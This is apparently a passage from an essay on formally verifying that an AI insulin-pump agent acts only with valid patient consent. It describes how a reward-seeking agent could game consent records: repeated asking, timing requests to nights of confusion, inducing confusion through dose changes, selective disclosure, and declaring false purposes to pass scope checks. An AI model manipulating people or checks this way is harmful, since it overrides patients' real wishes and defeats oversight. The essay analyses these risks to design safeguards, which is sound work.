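The average doesn't show how the violations are distributed. If all 1,000 actions rely on a single record, as hundreds of small changes to Ana's dose might, the expected number of violations is still 50, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 1,000, all against the same person.

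The agent may also use some records more than others. Suppose it holds records from 100 patients, five of them invalid. It acts once on each valid record but ten times on each invalid one, perhaps because confused patients never object. Then 50 of its 145 actions, or 34%, lack valid consent, even though 95% of the records are valid.

An engineer might hope to prove *Valid* by modelling patients cautiously. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification for each one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends this kind of vagueness. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without being exact, and that is enough for many safety proofs. It would also be enough for part of Ana's case, because a verifier could show that her glucose stays in range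 whatever she eats within certain limits.

For consent, the method leads to a dilemma. If the set includes any behaviour in which Ana taps "yes" without understanding the question, a record doesn't guarantee validity, and the only agent that provably satisfies *Valid* is one that never acts. If the engineer removes those behaviours, the proof succeeds because she has assumed what it was supposed to show. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raises a more general version of this problem, asking how anyone would construct a sound but cautious model of human psychology, or a specification under which an AI system won't exploit it.

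So a verifier can prove that the agent acts only with valid consent if someone else supplies the link from records to validity.

### When the agent benefits from a yes

The agent's behaviour can weaken that link. *Recorded* is an implication, so an agent can satisfy it either by not acting when there is no record, as the engineer intended, or by causing a record to be made. An agent that earns reward by acting has an incentive to cause the record.

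A consent record is a proxy for valid consent, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for a concept like harm can match people's judgments in normal conditions but stop matching them when a system optimises for the proxy.

Repeated asking can quickly produce a yes from people who don't want to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 patients want to share their readings and say yes the first time. The other 900 don't want to, but each has a 2% chance of agreeing by mistake or from weariness every time the agent asks. The agent stops asking a patient once it has a yes.

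| Requests per patient, at most | Genuine yeses | Mistaken or weary yeses | Share of records that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| 5 | 100 | 86 | 54% |
| 30 | 100 | 409 | 20% |

The "since" rule gives the same result whether or not twenty-nine refusals came before the yes. In reality, people's answers aren't independent. Some patients would become angrier and more determined with each request, and others would give in sooner than assumed in the table. According to Singh, people already accept whatever terms a company offers, because the terms are complex and people have no power to negotiate.

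The table also undermines the 95% figure. If a clinic measures the validity of its records while its agent asks once, that measurement no longer applies after the agent learns to ask thirty times. The premise that the proof needs therefore depends on the policy of the system being verified, not only on the patients.

Timing works in the same way. If patients agree to 20% of requests at noon and 60% at 03:00, an agent that learns from results will send its requests at night, even without any theory of low blood sugar. Its dose changes also affect when Ana is confused, so it could learn to raise the dose, wait and then ask. Selective disclosure is a third route, since an agent can learn which true facts to leave out, and all three can operate together.

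An agent can also change the purpose it declares for an action. When the marketing agent in Kadaboina's 2026 test tried to exceed its authorised scope, the check relied on the purpose the agent declared. Nobody had rewarded that agent for finding a purpose that would pass the check. If it were rewarded for this, it would need only a few attempts.

### Limits on requests

The simplest remedy is a cap. For example, the agent may not ask Ana about a purpose again within four months of a refusal, like the websites in the EU governments' draft:

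$$\Box\,\forall p\;\big(\mathsf{Ask}(a,p)\rightarrow\neg\blacklozenge_{[0,\,4\text{ months}]}\,\mathsf{Refuse}(a,p)\big)$$

A verifier can prove that an AI system acts only with consent, because the consent and the action both pass through the agent's own program. In the invented example, allowing one request instead of thirty raises the share of genuine consent records from 20% to 85%.

The agent can get around the formula by dividing "research" into thirty narrower purposes and asking about each one, so the cap should also count all requests to the same person. But then a trivial question in the morning could use up the request that the agent needs in the evening, and Ana may miss something she would have wanted, such as a new study of her own complications. An exception for "important changes" would help her only if someone other than the agent decides what is important. The clinic can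 reduce these problems by letting Ana reopen the question herself at any time.

A cap on the number of requests doesn't stop the agent from choosing when to ask, and one request at 03:00 may be enough. The clinic could restrict non-urgent requests to the daytime, and proving that the agent complies would be as easy as it is for the cap.

### Independent collection of consent

Alternatively, the clinic can have a nurse, or a separate program with no stake in the answer, write the request, choose the time and record the reply. The agent can read the record but can't create one or contact Ana. This addresses the incentive directly, because the agent no longer has the option of asking more.

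It also fits Davidad's proposal for dealing with superhuman persuasion. He suggests that one could forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, and have other AI systems reject any action that carries a meaningful message. Under that rule an agent couldn't ask for consent, so someone else would have to ask.

Having someone other than the agent collect consent has considerable drawbacks. A nurse who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 requests works 83 hours, and there may be no nurse at 03:00. Someone also has to tell the nurse what the agent intends. If the agent does this, it can still shape the request by how it describes the task. The collector may also have an interest in the answer. A company that charges the research group for each consent has the same reason to want a yes as the agent had.

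The engineer can prove that the agent has no write access to the consent records, but she can't prove in the same way that it has no influence over them, because it still treats the patients the nurse will interview.

### Probabilistic bounds

If perfect validity is out of reach, the specification could demand that at least a share 1 − δ of actions have valid consent:

$$P(\mathsf{Valid}(x)\mid\mathsf{Act}(x))\ge 1-\delta$$

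The clinic then needs evidence for the bound. It could choose actions at random and have trained interviewers examine the consent behind each one. If *n* independent audits find no invalid consent, the highest rate of invalidity still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the *x* for which

$$(1-x)^n=0.05\qquad\text{so}\qquad x\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The clinic needs about 300 audits that find no invalid consent to show that at most 1% of actions lack valid consent, and about 3,000 to show that at most 0.1% do. The interviewers must also be able to recognise invalid consent, which is difficult because patients forget and assessors disagree about capacity. The clinic must restart the count whenever the agent's policy changes.

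Setting a bound of 1% means deciding in advance to tolerate about ten violations in every thousand actions. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public set such risk levels through collective deliberation. That seems right for the safety of a bridge, but it fits consent less well, because the claim that the agent breaches belongs to one patient, and a majority can't waive it for her.

The violations may also be concentrated in one group. If 5% of patients read the clinic's language badly and 20% of their consents are invalid, while everyone else's are valid, the overall rate is 1% and the clinic meets its bound. The clinic can require the bound to hold for each group separately, but this multiplies the number of audits.

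### Refusal by default

The most cautious remedy is for the agent to treat every doubtful yes as a no. Dalrymple and colleagues call a condition "conservative" when it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, the agent might act only if Ana answered a test question correctly, had a normal glucose reading, took at least a minute to reply and has since confirmed her answer.

The conditions also make the agent ignore some valid consents. Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 yeses are valid, and that the conditions screen out 90% of the invalid ones and 20% of the valid ones. The agent then acts on 760 valid consents and 5 invalid ones. The share of actions without valid consent falls from 5% to about 0.7%, but 190 patients who validly agreed don't get what they agreed to. This loss is tolerable for a research project. Singh wants requests to be explicit without being tedious, and a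 minute's wait followed by a quiz and a confirmation is tedious.

With the pump, refusing an action isn't automatically safe. Ammann gives an example of a specification that limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But if Ana's glucose is falling because the agent raised her dose an hour ago, doing nothing leaves her in danger that the agent created. The engineer therefore has to specify what the agent does instead of the refused action.

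*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that suits this problem. An advanced controller runs the system, with a simple, cautious controller as backup. The verifier only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the system stays in a state from which the simple controller can bring it back to safety, not that the advanced controller is always safe. The clinic could explain the simple controller to Ana on Monday, when she is well, and get her consent to it. The agent may adjust her dose within the limits she set as long as the simple controller could still restore a safe glucose level without asking her anything. At 03:00 the simple controller takes over, so the agent doesn't need her answer.

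She gives up some of the benefit of the cleverer agent, because it must avoid any dose that the simple controller couldn't correct. The design also requires that mistakes be correctable. No controller can retrieve a glucose reading once the research group has read it, so the agent has to be right about her consent before it shares one.
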